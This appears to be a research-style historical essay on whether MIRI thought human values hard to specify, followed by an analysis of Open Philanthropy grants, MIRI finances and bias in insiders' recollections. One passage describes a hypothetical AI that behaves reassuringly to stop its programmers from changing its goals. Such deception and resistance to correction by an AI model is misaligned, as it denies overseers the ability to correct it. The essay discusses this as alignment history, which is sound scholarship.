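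An AI that understood human values might still lie about them or stay silent, so Barnett wanted something people could consult openly and connect to another program, for example to score an AI's behaviour during training. Bensinger asked what this would add, since an AI could already consult a human. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, someone pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short program. Others answered that a person on the phone would be too slow, and know too little about the AI's situation, to judge every decision. Engineers could instead build a language model into the AI.

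The historical question is whether MIRI's writers thought a specification of values would be hard to get and worth having. How much it would help is a separate question about AI.

### A sentence about extracting preferences

Barnett quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares called human preferences "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory" and wrote that safely extracting them "from a model of a human" would not be easy. Barnett took this to mean that it is difficult to find out what people value. He replied that GPT-4 was already quite good at extracting preferences from human data.

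Bensinger read the same sentence differently because of what follows it. Soares wrote next that the extraction method would have to survive drastic changes in how the AI represented the person, which might be as a simple set of rewards at first and later as a body made of cells and atoms. On Bensinger's reading, the "model of a human" is part of the AI, and programmers have to find the person's preferences inside it and connect them to the AI's own goals, so that the AI pursues what it believes the person wants. GPT-4 can answer questions about right and wrong without anyone having done this.

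An earlier version of the paper supports Bensinger. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, suggested marking off part of the AI's picture of the world as the "model of the operator", writing explicit rules for extracting preferences from it, and using them to change how the AI rates outcomes. He wrote this in January 2015, years before GPT-4, so he could not have been trying to explain away its abilities. The sentence Barnett chose is therefore poor evidence for Barnett's claim.

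He could have found a better passage in the 2015 version. Soares imagined an AI that learned values from labelled examples and asked its operators about anything the examples left unclear. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation. By the time it asked whether happy-looking human shapes needed to have brains, the programmers would have lost interest. People find the answer obvious, but Soares warned that "it may not be obvious to the system". GPT-4 did not need to ask that question. In his next section, Soares added that an AI with a good enough model of humans might already have the information to answer it. The difficulty would be designing the AI to use that information "in exactly the right way".

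Soares thought that specifying values by hand was "difficult if not impossible". He said the same about writing a rule for recognising cats in a video, and in both cases he proposed training a system on examples instead. GPT-4 learned what it knows about human values from examples, so its success does not contradict his claim about specifying them by hand.

Before replying to Barnett, Soares looked at the paper again. He quoted its abstract, which warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended", and took this as support for his sense that "this isn't hindsight bias". The check was sensible, but he used the 2016 version. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper that January, instead warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which is much closer to the difficulty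 Barnett had in mind. Still, Soares held both views in 2015, since he had already written in the introduction to that year's version that a system able to figure out what people intended "is not compelled to act accordingly".

### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't reach her. The Pump does not accept English, so you use her photograph to identify her and set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because each new rule leaves out something else you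 care about.

Barnett thought Yudkowsky's essay was about getting all the judgments a person would make into the wish. Because the essay said that a finite message could describe all the judgments "you would make", he also thought a specification should be good enough if it produced an AI that judged about as well as an ordinary person.

Yudkowsky replied that he had been writing about what an AI has to want. If human values are complicated, engineers have more to put into the AI's preferences, and he thought nobody knew how to put anything there reliably. He compared better predictions of human judgments to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but rough bearings are not why it is so hard to build.

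The text supports part of each reading. The Pump brings about whatever you enter into it, so the story never involves a machine that receives the right goal but fails to adopt it. Only the specification goes wrong, as Barnett says. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a safe genie "must share the same values that led you to make the wish", and a genie that merely knew your values would not meet that condition.

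In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note above the essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that the essay's point was the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest program that could describe them. Readers now see the note before the original text, but it is a retrospective account.

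Yudkowsky is right that the Pump has no mind. He is also right that GPT-4 does not refute the claim about complexity, because GPT-4 is itself an enormous program. But he opened the essay with three kinds of genie and later discussed what a more intelligent genie might do. According to Bensinger, he gave the same example in a 2011 paper, where he explicitly discussed an agent's "utility function", the formula for what it tries to maximise. Readers who applied the story to AI were therefore doing what Yudkowsky himself had done. The 2011 paper still supports his main point, though, because a utility function describes what an agent wants.

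Barnett replied under the essay that he had never held the view the note rejected. He described the problem in the story as "outer alignment", a later term for choosing the right goal for an AI, as opposed to getting the AI to adopt it. Yudkowsky called this distinction "ahistorical" because someone else had invented it years after he wrote the essay. The term could still describe the story accurately, but that wouldn't show that Yudkowsky divided the problem that way in 2007.

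Yudkowsky then restated his essay's point as the claim that you can't say what you want by "putting crisp physical predicates on reality". Barnett said he did not dispute this. Seventeen years after the essay appeared, the two agreed on what it literally claimed but were arguing about its role in MIRI's larger case.

### Mickey's broom and the "whole problem"

Barnett found better evidence for his claim in a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said that the critical work was mostly in "designing an effective value learning process" and in making sure that the AI's search for the best action was "correctly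 hooked up" to the result. Barnett inferred that MIRI thought both parts were hard, which is a fair reading.

Bensinger answered that the broom illustrates how hard it is to define even a small task so that an AI can pursue it as far as it can without doing serious harm. That is still a difficulty about definitions, so it does little to rebut Barnett. Bensinger also objected that Barnett had left out the context of Soares's remark about specifying objectives correctly. Soares made the remark at the start of the talk to introduce a quotation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Bensinger took to be about getting the right content into an AI's goals. But in the same quotation Russell called human values "very difficult to pin down".

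Barnett's strongest evidence comes from a page on the Arbital website. The page, which Barnett assumed Yudkowsky had written, describes "the central problem of value identification" as finding a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". Finding this function, the page says, "probably solves the whole problem". It also says that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for a simpler function that could learn V from evidence had immediately failed.

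Barnett cited this passage after Bensinger wrote that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem. The passage makes Bensinger's statement hard to accept as it stands. In 2024, Barnett also cited a passage on another Arbital page that attributes the difficulty of making a nice AI to the fact that "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

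The vocabulary made this harder to follow. Arbital defined value identification as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent", and Bensinger couldn't tell whether this meant in the agent's beliefs or in its goals. MIRI usually wrote "value specification" instead, and Bensinger suspected that MIRI's use of the term had been "needlessly confusing". He recalled that in 2014 the staff had reluctantly chosen it to name the part of alignment that would remain once someone could make an AI reliably maximise diamonds. They had thought this was a "smallish but nontrivial part" of the problem.

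The contents page of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda fits his memory. Value specification is one of the three main research headings, but it gets about two pages, while the design of highly reliable agents gets about five.

### What an author can settle about an old text

Yudkowsky told Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get superintelligences to predict what people would approve of. He said that anyone whose "clever textual close reading" showed otherwise had reached a contradiction and should start over. At the other extreme, a reviewer of Barnett's post later argued that people who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 have a better idea of what the essays said than people who read them in 2008. The reviewer rejected Yudkowsky's account of his own essay and invoked the "Death of the Author", the literary doctrine that a writer's intentions do not fix the meaning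 of a text.

What an essay's words mean, what its author intended, and what readers could reasonably take from it are different questions. An author has no more authority than a careful reader over what the words mean, and may be at a disadvantage, because someone who remembers what he meant to say can easily overlook what he left out. He knows more than anyone else about what he intended, but a memory of intentions from 2007 needs support from other texts of the period. What readers could reasonably take from the essay depends on what was available to them at the time, so an intention the author never made clear does not count against their reading.

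There is good evidence that Yudkowsky correctly remembers what he expected of superintelligences. Soares's paper supports his memory, as does a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2016, in which programmers build an AI to produce smiles. The AI can hold a conversation and realises that the programmers would not want what it is planning, so it behaves reassuringly to keep them from changing its goals. But Barnett had asked about specification, and Yudkowsky's memory could be entirely right without answering that question.

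Bensinger relied less on authority. He acknowledged that anyone who suspected Yudkowsky and Soares of revising history would not be convinced by hearing them restate their old beliefs, so he went through Barnett's quotations one at a time. He also criticised his own 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", in which he had warned that an AI would keep following the goal its programmers wrote, even after it understood what they had meant. Ten years later he said that some of its points seemed false or confusingly written, because it assumed programmers could write such a goal by hand. He added that he had published it before he worked at MIRI. His criticism was candid, but it also weakened a text that Barnett was using as evidence.

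Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger each spent much of their replies to Barnett denying that MIRI had expected AIs not to understand human values, although he had written that he was not claiming this. Soares apologised for making him repeat himself. Barnett later put a warning at the top of his post, much as Yudkowsky did with his 2007 essay on wishes. Barnett's warning is easier to trust because it repeats something he had already said in the body of the post, whereas the wishes essay has no sentence separating what an AI predicts from what it wants.

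A year later Barnett stood by his post but called its language careless. He restated his main idea, writing that people who theorised about AI safety around 2015, particularly on LessWrong, had commonly expected an AI to pursue a subtly flawed goal to the letter, and that language models usually did not do this. Quotations from three people at MIRI can't establish what a whole community believed, so supporting the restated claim would require a much wider search.

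Yudkowsky wished that his past conversations were "archived to a common place" so that he could show Barnett how often he had distinguished between prediction and preference, "as I would now term it". Those conversations would mostly confirm a point Barnett had already granted. It would be more useful to find one in which somebody asked Yudkowsky what it would mean if an AI far short of superintelligence could judge outcomes about as well as people do. Yudkowsky said that MIRI had no advance disclaimer about this because nobody had predicted GPT-4. If such an archive existed, ideally someone with no stake in the argument would search it, since either side could probably find passages that suited it.

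### Language before superintelligence

Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early", for example before it could match humans in general science ability. This is consistent with a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." The writer was arguing that AI would be able to control Earth's destiny soon after it could understand English, since computers had gone from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters in only a few decades. The exchange is good evidence of what Yudkowsky expected about timing, but it does not mention alignment.

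Timing might still explain why specification looked so hard. Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected AI to understand language only shortly before it became generally intelligent, too late for that understanding to be used for alignment. Under that expectation, programmers would have to define human values without an AI that already understood them. A commenter called gallabytes went further and told Yudkowsky that he had "very clearly" thought this late understanding was a major part of the problem.

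Bensinger replied that the Yudkowsky of 2008, if told that AI would master language years before superintelligence, would not have said that this solved a major part of the problem. No document can confirm that. Bensinger's other argument, which is easier to test, is that if MIRI had thought AI's poor grasp of language was a big part of why alignment was hard, somebody there would probably have said so at some point in twenty years, and the statement should be easy to find.

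The argument from silence is a good one here, because MIRI's staff published a great deal about why alignment was hard and their critics had strong reason to search those writings. It counts heavily against gallabytes's claim but less against Barnett's guess, which is about an assumption that MIRI's staff may have shared without writing down.

### How good a specification had to be

The texts show that MIRI's writers expected a superintelligence to understand people but did not think this would be enough to make it care. The writers also considered human values hard to specify and treated specifying them as a real part of the problem. The texts leave unclear whether anything like GPT-4's judgment would have satisfied these writers.

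Barnett saw two ways to read the Arbital passage about the "whole problem". Either Yudkowsky wanted a function far better than human judgment, or he considered a problem unsolved in 2017 that language models had nearly solved by 2023. The words "in all its glory" favour the first reading, as does the requirement that the function work from a physical description of the entire universe. MIRI's machine learning agenda also supports it. In that agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) wrote that solutions had to apply to systems much more capable than those of the day, and that a solution that depended on a system's inability to think of a particular strategy would be unsatisfactory in the long term. By that standard, sensible answers from GPT-4 would not be enough, because a far more capable AI might find outcomes that GPT-4 rated highly but people would hate.

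On the other side, Barnett could quote Yudkowsky's later statement that he was not asking for an AI aligned "on exact human values". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tried to reconcile the two by arguing that Yudkowsky wanted something close to perfect alignment eventually, but an easier target at first, such as an AI that accepts correction. Wentworth believed that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have recognised his summary of their views as readily in 2016 as in 2023. Barnett replied that there was no way to prove what they would have said.

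The old passages that the two sides exchanged contain no standard for how closely an AI's judgments would have to match people's before the problem counted as solved. Soares came closest to naming a test in 2023. He predicted that upcoming models, if trained only on data up to 1990, would not come up with an idea like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. But he said this was only tangentially a test of the ability he had in mind.

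## What grant writeups, budgets and paper counts show

Grants and budgets have amounts and dates, so they are easier to agree on than the meaning of an old essay. They help test some common claims about the early field: that funders neglected theory, that researchers neglected experiments, and that money drew people from theory into machine learning.

### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016

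Before Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, it asked to see some of MIRI's best recent work, and MIRI sent five results. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had asked in particular for work by newer staff because it wanted to know how much an extra researcher would contribute. This also helped exclude older work that Paul Christiano, one of the foundation's technical advisers, might have done with MIRI.

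The other technical advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four advisers reviewed each paper in detail, except for one result that MIRI had not written up. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

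Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the paper on self-reasoning, whose reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The foundation compared the combined output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. That comparison covers only these five results, not everything MIRI had done since 2000.

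MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews were little evidence about its progress. The foundation published a link to the prediction but still had the impression that progress had been limited.

The document also criticized MIRI for having "very little hands-on experience with machine learning", apart from Jessica Taylor, and for communicating in ways that had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. Critics still make the first point, and the document shows that it did not depend on hindsight.

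The foundation gave several reasons for making a grant anyway. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to judge the results. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The foundation hoped that the new machine learning agenda would improve the research, and expected a grant to bring more technical people into the field. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and to compensate its staff for the time they spent on the review.

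Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for any amount up to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would best signal its attitude to MIRI. Because the grant's size was partly a signal and partly thanks for past work, it is a poor measure of how much the foundation valued the theory.

### The larger grants that followed

In October 2017, fourteen months later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to the grant Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

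The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. Logical induction was the result MIRI had not written up in 2016 and had asked the foundation to keep confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it then. By 2017 the foundation had also made more grants in AI safety, and it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

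On balance, the opinions of Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can support a project for that reason even if it thinks the project will probably fail, so the larger grant doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had come to share MIRI's view.

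Open Philanthropy explained less in its writeups of later grants. In 2019 and 2020, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amounts by combining its members' judgments. The 2020 grant was for $7.7 million, including $1.46 million from Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. MIRI (2020) expected this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years.

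Even the amount of a grant may need checking. The page for the 2019 grant gives $2,652,500, but Timelines recorded $2,112,500 that February. Both figures are correct, because Open Philanthropy added money in November and updated the page. With the revised figure, the four grants from 2016 to 2020 total $14.6 million.

### Dewey's estimates of July 2017

Between the first two grants, Dewey published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design", the part of MIRI's theory that the 2016 review had examined. In his summary, MIRI argued that people may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI is capable enough. It also argued that designers who lack a satisfying account of how the AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes, and that even minor ones could lead to catastrophe. Dewey accepted much of this but doubted that MIRI's research would supply an account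 that engineers could use.

He thought there was about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. One obvious candidate was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns from its observations. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this fell well short of what MIRI hoped its own theory would provide.

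Dewey also thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising, especially what he called "learning to reason from humans". In this approach, which he took largely from Christiano's writing, researchers train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. He expected it to suit the machine learning methods of the day, and it didn't require researchers to foresee and formally solve every important problem before building the system.

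Based on the theory's applicability and its lack of strong advocates among AI researchers, he gave it roughly a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if it matured and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% to allow for other research, and considered the lower figure the one that mattered for funding decisions. He put a question mark after both percentages. The 10% must have been an overall judgment, because multiplying 20% by the 25% left over from his other estimate gives only 5%.

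Dewey also offered evidence against his own view. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. The same problems could have kept AI researchers from taking up the rest of MIRI's theory, though he thought this less likely because the foundation's advisers had engaged closely with the work.

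Soares replied that MIRI did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or literally proven safe. He worried about early design choices that look small but cause major problems later. His example was the 1970s decision to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He wrote that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will have to deal with it, not because he had a particular disaster in mind.

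Before publishing, Dewey showed a draft to colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff. Many disagreed with his arguments or numbers, and some disagreed with one another. He thought some of the draft was very likely mistaken, but he didn't know which parts. He published it as "an unambiguous snapshot" of his beliefs, a phrase Timelines quotes, instead of spending a long time revising it in private, where few outsiders could have corrected him.

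Few documents from the early field are as useful as Dewey's post, which is dated, gives probabilities and reasons, and was written more than five years before ChatGPT. It is also evidence against two simplified stories, because a 10% chance of significant help is too high for someone who considered the theory worthless and too low for someone who regarded it as the field's main hope.

It can't show that he was right, because a 25% forecast is compatible with either outcome and researchers still disagree about whether training on human feedback will be enough for systems far more capable than today's. It also doesn't give the foundation's official position. Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about funding its growth, but three months later the foundation made its much larger grant, which Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support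 (2017)* credits to a different investigator, Nick Beckstead.

### Whether MIRI lacked money

MIRI's share of Open Philanthropy's AI funding depends heavily on which grants are counted. The foundation's best-known AI grants of 2016 and 2017 include $30 million to OpenAI and $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal deep learning institute where Yoshua Bengio works, which Open Philanthropy (2017) described as one of the world's preeminent labs. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, reports another $5.5 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley. MIRI's two grants came to $4.25 million, which is 10% of the money in these five grants, or 35% if the OpenAI grant is excluded.

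MIRI's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects, provide a better test of whether MIRI was short of money.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1.63m | $1.31m | $0.75m |
| 2013 | $1.72m | $0.70m | $1.78m |
| 2014 | $1.13m | $0.95m | $2.19m |
| 2015 | $1.66m | $1.65m | $2.26m |
| 2016 | $2.36m | $1.76m | $3.10m |
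| 2017 | $5.94m | $2.12m | $7.65m |
| 2018 | $5.71m | $3.66m | $8.91m |
| 2019 | $4.76m | $6.05m | $8.62m |

MIRI's spending fell by almost half in 2013, when it turned to mathematics. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and its income from services dropped from $295,000 to about $1,000. Its net assets more than doubled in 2013, although a reader who saw only the totals might think it was in trouble.

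In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop putting additional time into fundraising if MIRI could spend $3 million to $4 million a year and keep two years' reserves. MIRI was far from that in 2016, but by the end of 2018 it was spending $3.66 million a year and had net assets worth 2.4 years of spending, though some of those assets may have been hard to spend quickly. The claim that lack of money held back MIRI's theoretical work is plausible for 2016 but weak for 2018, when MIRI was hiring more slowly than it had planned.

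### How much of the field was theoretical

Estimating theory's share of the whole field also requires figures for other organisations. The fullest early figures are in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which Sebastian Farquhar wrote in February 2017. He included groups that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of extinction or similar catastrophe from superintelligent machines, and he tried to count money when the groups spent it rather than when funders announced it.

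For 2016, Farquhar estimated spending on technical safety research at $4.66 million. Universities accounted for $1.22 million, companies for $1.60 million, and non-profits for $1.84 million. MIRI was the only non-profit doing such research, so if everything MIRI did counts as theory and nothing else does:

$$\text{theoretical share} = \frac{1.84}{1.22 + 1.60 + 1.84} \approx 39\%$$

The same calculation puts theory's share at 100% for 2014 and 70% for 2015. MIRI's spending nearly doubled over those two years. The share fell because other people started doing safety research, not because anyone cut the budget for theory.

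The result depends heavily on definitions. Farquhar excluded work on subjects such as verification and transparency if people did it for reasons other than AI safety. Adding some mainstream research shows how much this exclusion matters. AI Impacts estimates that the 2016 budget of the US National Science Foundation's programme in information and intelligent systems was $194.9 million. Nobody knows what fraction of this was relevant to safety, so the 5% in the table is only an illustration.

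| What counts, in 2016 | Theory | Total | Theoretical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research, with all university work also counted as theory | $3.06m | $4.66m | 66% |
| Technical safety research, with only MIRI counted as theory | $1.84m | $4.66m | 39% |
| The same theory, as a share of all AI safety spending, including strategy and outreach | $1.84m | $6.56m | 28% |
| Technical safety research, with only half of MIRI's work counted as theory | $0.92m | $4.66m | 20% |
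| Technical safety research plus 5% of the NSF programme | $1.84m | $14.41m | 13% |
| Technical safety research plus the whole NSF programme | $1.84m | $199.56m | 0.9% |

The 20% row counts only agent foundations as theory and assumes MIRI followed its 2016 plan to split its time. That figure is probably too low, because the machine learning agenda was also theoretical and got less time than planned. The 66% figure is certainly too high, because some of the university projects studied deep networks.

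Farquhar's figure for MIRI in 2014 and 2015 matches the total spending on MIRI's tax forms to the nearest $10,000, so it includes management, fundraising and outreach. He didn't mention this flaw, but he did warn about his figures for companies, which assume that each researcher cost $300,000 a year. A researcher who left MIRI for DeepMind would therefore have added $300,000 a year to the figure for companies, even if they did no more safety work than before.

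Counting people avoids that problem. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had at most one or two each. MIRI therefore employed between half and two thirds of the safety researchers at these four organisations.

In early 2017, Farquhar thought MIRI's agenda was still the field's largest coherent research project, and that more people should take up others, such as "Concrete problems in AI safety", for the sake of diversity. People now rarely associate that view with the period. Five months later, Dewey thought other researchers and funders were likely to neglect MIRI's kind of theory. They could both be right, because theory had a large share of a tiny field, but hardly anyone outside MIRI was working on it or wanted to fund it.

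### What counting papers adds

The available bibliographies don't sort early AI safety papers into theory and experiment. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel tried to list every formally written paper that safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 in all. They separated technical work from work on subjects such as forecasting and policy, so a theorem about decision-making and an experiment on a neural network both count as technical.

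*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* also favours theory in its rules for inclusion. It leaves out papers that would probably exist without any concern about transformative AI, because far too many papers have some bearing on safety to include them all. A paper on the decision theory of advanced agents easily passes this test, but a paper on making image classifiers more robust may not. In the comments, someone objected to the omission of robustness work by Dan Hendrycks and others. One of the compilers added the papers but expected to drop them at the next review. The compilers could also recognise papers more easily if they mentioned advanced AI, and MIRI's papers usually mentioned it.

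The direction of a trend can depend on what one counts. Riedel and Deibel found that technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. When other organisations are included, the number of papers fell less, from 92 to 82. Blog posts and similar web pages rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel cautioned that their coverage of blog posts was haphazard and that they might not yet have found many of the papers from 2020. They also dated papers by formal publication where possible, so "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper co-written by Soares, counts as a 2020 paper although it was available by 2017.

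Other studies use categories that can't answer the question. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks for work on robustness, interpretability and learning from rewards. Agent foundations fits none of these, so its share would be close to zero by definition, though CSET acknowledged that its three categories were not exhaustive. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) has a category for theory, but it covers arguments for ways of thinking about the problem, which need not involve mathematics. That review also found that the field published little before about 2015, so it can't show what researchers were doing when MIRI chose theory in 2013.

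Someone could settle much of this by reading the papers from 2000 to 2018 and recording whether each one proved something, ran an experiment or did neither. Two people should classify the papers independently and publish the results under both a narrow and a broad definition of AI safety.

### Whether funding changed what researchers did

Grant pages and tax forms can't show that money caused anyone to change direction, but their dates rule out the simplest version of that claim for MIRI. MIRI announced its machine learning agenda in May 2016, three months before Open Philanthropy's first grant. By July 2017, three months before the much larger grant, MIRI had said it would do relatively little work on the agenda over the next year. The foundation therefore increased its support just after MIRI had moved back towards the theoretical work that the foundation doubted, and it did so mainly because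 of a theoretical result.

MIRI's leaders could still have started the machine learning agenda in the hope of funding. They had talked with Open Philanthropy's staff for years and might have guessed that the agenda would appeal to them. But several of MIRI's leaders had also come to expect AGI sooner, which would have been reason enough to start it. The order of events fits both explanations.

Funding can also change the mix of research in a field without changing any researcher's views. In 2022, Open Philanthropy put $14.5 million into alignment projects on deep learning systems. A grant programme like that attracts students who already work on neural networks, so the share of experimental research will rise even if every theorist keeps doing the same work.

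To separate the influence of funding from researchers' own changes of mind, one could compare theorists who had secure money for any topic, such as tenured professors, with theorists who had to apply for their next grant. If both groups took up experiments at about the same time and rate, the researchers had probably changed their minds. If the secure group mostly stayed with theory while the others switched soon after learning what funders preferred, funding would be the better explanation. Both groups had seen AlphaGo's success, so it couldn't easily account for the difference. The people compared should be of similar age, though, because tenured professors may also be slower to learn new methods.

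## Self-serving accounts and claims about what might have happened

Self-serving bias is the tendency to take more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones. It affects what people remember as well as how they explain it. Most people in this dispute have a career, a reputation or a record of grants to defend. For example, a theorist who took up experiments because funders preferred them would have good reason to remember the switch as a change of mind.

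### Grades and housework

*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) pooled 266 studies of how people explain events. People were more inclined to attribute good events than bad ones to something lasting about themselves, by an average of 0.96 standard deviations. This difference varied by culture, from 1.05 in American samples to 0.30 in Asian ones. The average effect in the 2004 meta-analysis of hindsight bias was 0.39.

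Some self-serving accounts may be reasonable. In 1975 Dale Miller and Michael Ross pointed out that people usually aim for success and expect it, so they have some grounds for crediting their own actions when they succeed. A researcher who attributes a success to her method and a failure to bad luck could be right both times.

Memory also tends to favor the person remembering. *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades* (Bahrick, Hall and Berger, 1996) compared 3,220 grades recalled by 99 college students with their school records. The students correctly recalled 89% of their A's but only 29% of their D's, and most of their mistakes raised the grade. Some of this pattern could come from guessing rather than vanity, since a good student who has forgotten a grade and guesses from their average will be right about the A's and wrong about the D's.

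Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, asked 37 married couples how much each partner contributed to twenty activities. On sixteen, the partners' estimates added up to more than 100%. Partners overclaimed even for causing arguments, though less than for things they could be proud of. This is probably because people remember their own actions more easily than someone else's. A safety researcher may therefore exaggerate the field's influence on AI, even when admitting that the influence was harmful.

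### The story each group would like to be true

Theorists who say that they were right and nobody listened are at most partly correct. Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that neural networks were opaque, and when ChatGPT came out, nobody could explain in detail how its network worked. But Open Philanthropy listened, giving MIRI four grants totaling $14.6 million, and in December 2020 Soares judged that MIRI's newer line of research had largely failed.

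People who worked on prosaic alignment can say that events vindicated them. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the most effective ways to stop language models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from researchers who mainly worried about future AGI. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer when they compare its outputs. Its developers meant it as a first step towards supervising AI on work that people can't judge for themselves. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came", which is the hardest fact for this group to explain.

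Funders want their past decisions to look prudent. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recorded that its advisers doubted MIRI's theory would help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, which makes that doubt look justified. But the foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, seven times what it had given MIRI by the end of that year. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT, which Ngo calls "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI".

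Former insiders often say they were once swept along and now see clearly. They do know things that outsiders don't. After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune he suspected other safety researchers were leaving because the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. Two years later, OpenAI delayed its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, as saying OpenAI's researchers had found the problem more widespread than they first thought.

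But some outsiders had objected to OpenAI years earlier, without needing to work there first. Jan Kulveit, a member of an alignment research group in Prague, commented that a more prescient Kokotajlo would never have joined the company, and that hardly anyone would then have noticed him. Insiders who come to regret working at a company get attention partly because they worked there.

### Ngo's history of the field

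Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* he describes the alignment community's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do). He argues that in practice the community's members did a great deal to advance capabilities, and that their way of reasoning let them believe they were helping.

People working on AI safety justified projects by their marginal benefit, which is the difference one more project makes given what everyone else will do. The future could go many ways, so researchers can usually find a scenario in which the work they want to do helps. Ngo thinks that money, prestige and the wish to matter decided which scenarios people found convincing. The community's habit of assuming good faith then kept anyone from saying so.

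One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. He remembers its leader, John Schulman, presenting it as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. The project led directly to ChatGPT, which a team member described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

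A researcher who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time commented that the history captured many real dynamics, and recalled telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was a bad one. This recollection supports Ngo's memory that people used the argument, although the researcher had just read Ngo's version. It is also a small example of a flattering recollection, since the researcher's main conclusion from the history was "i was right about all this".

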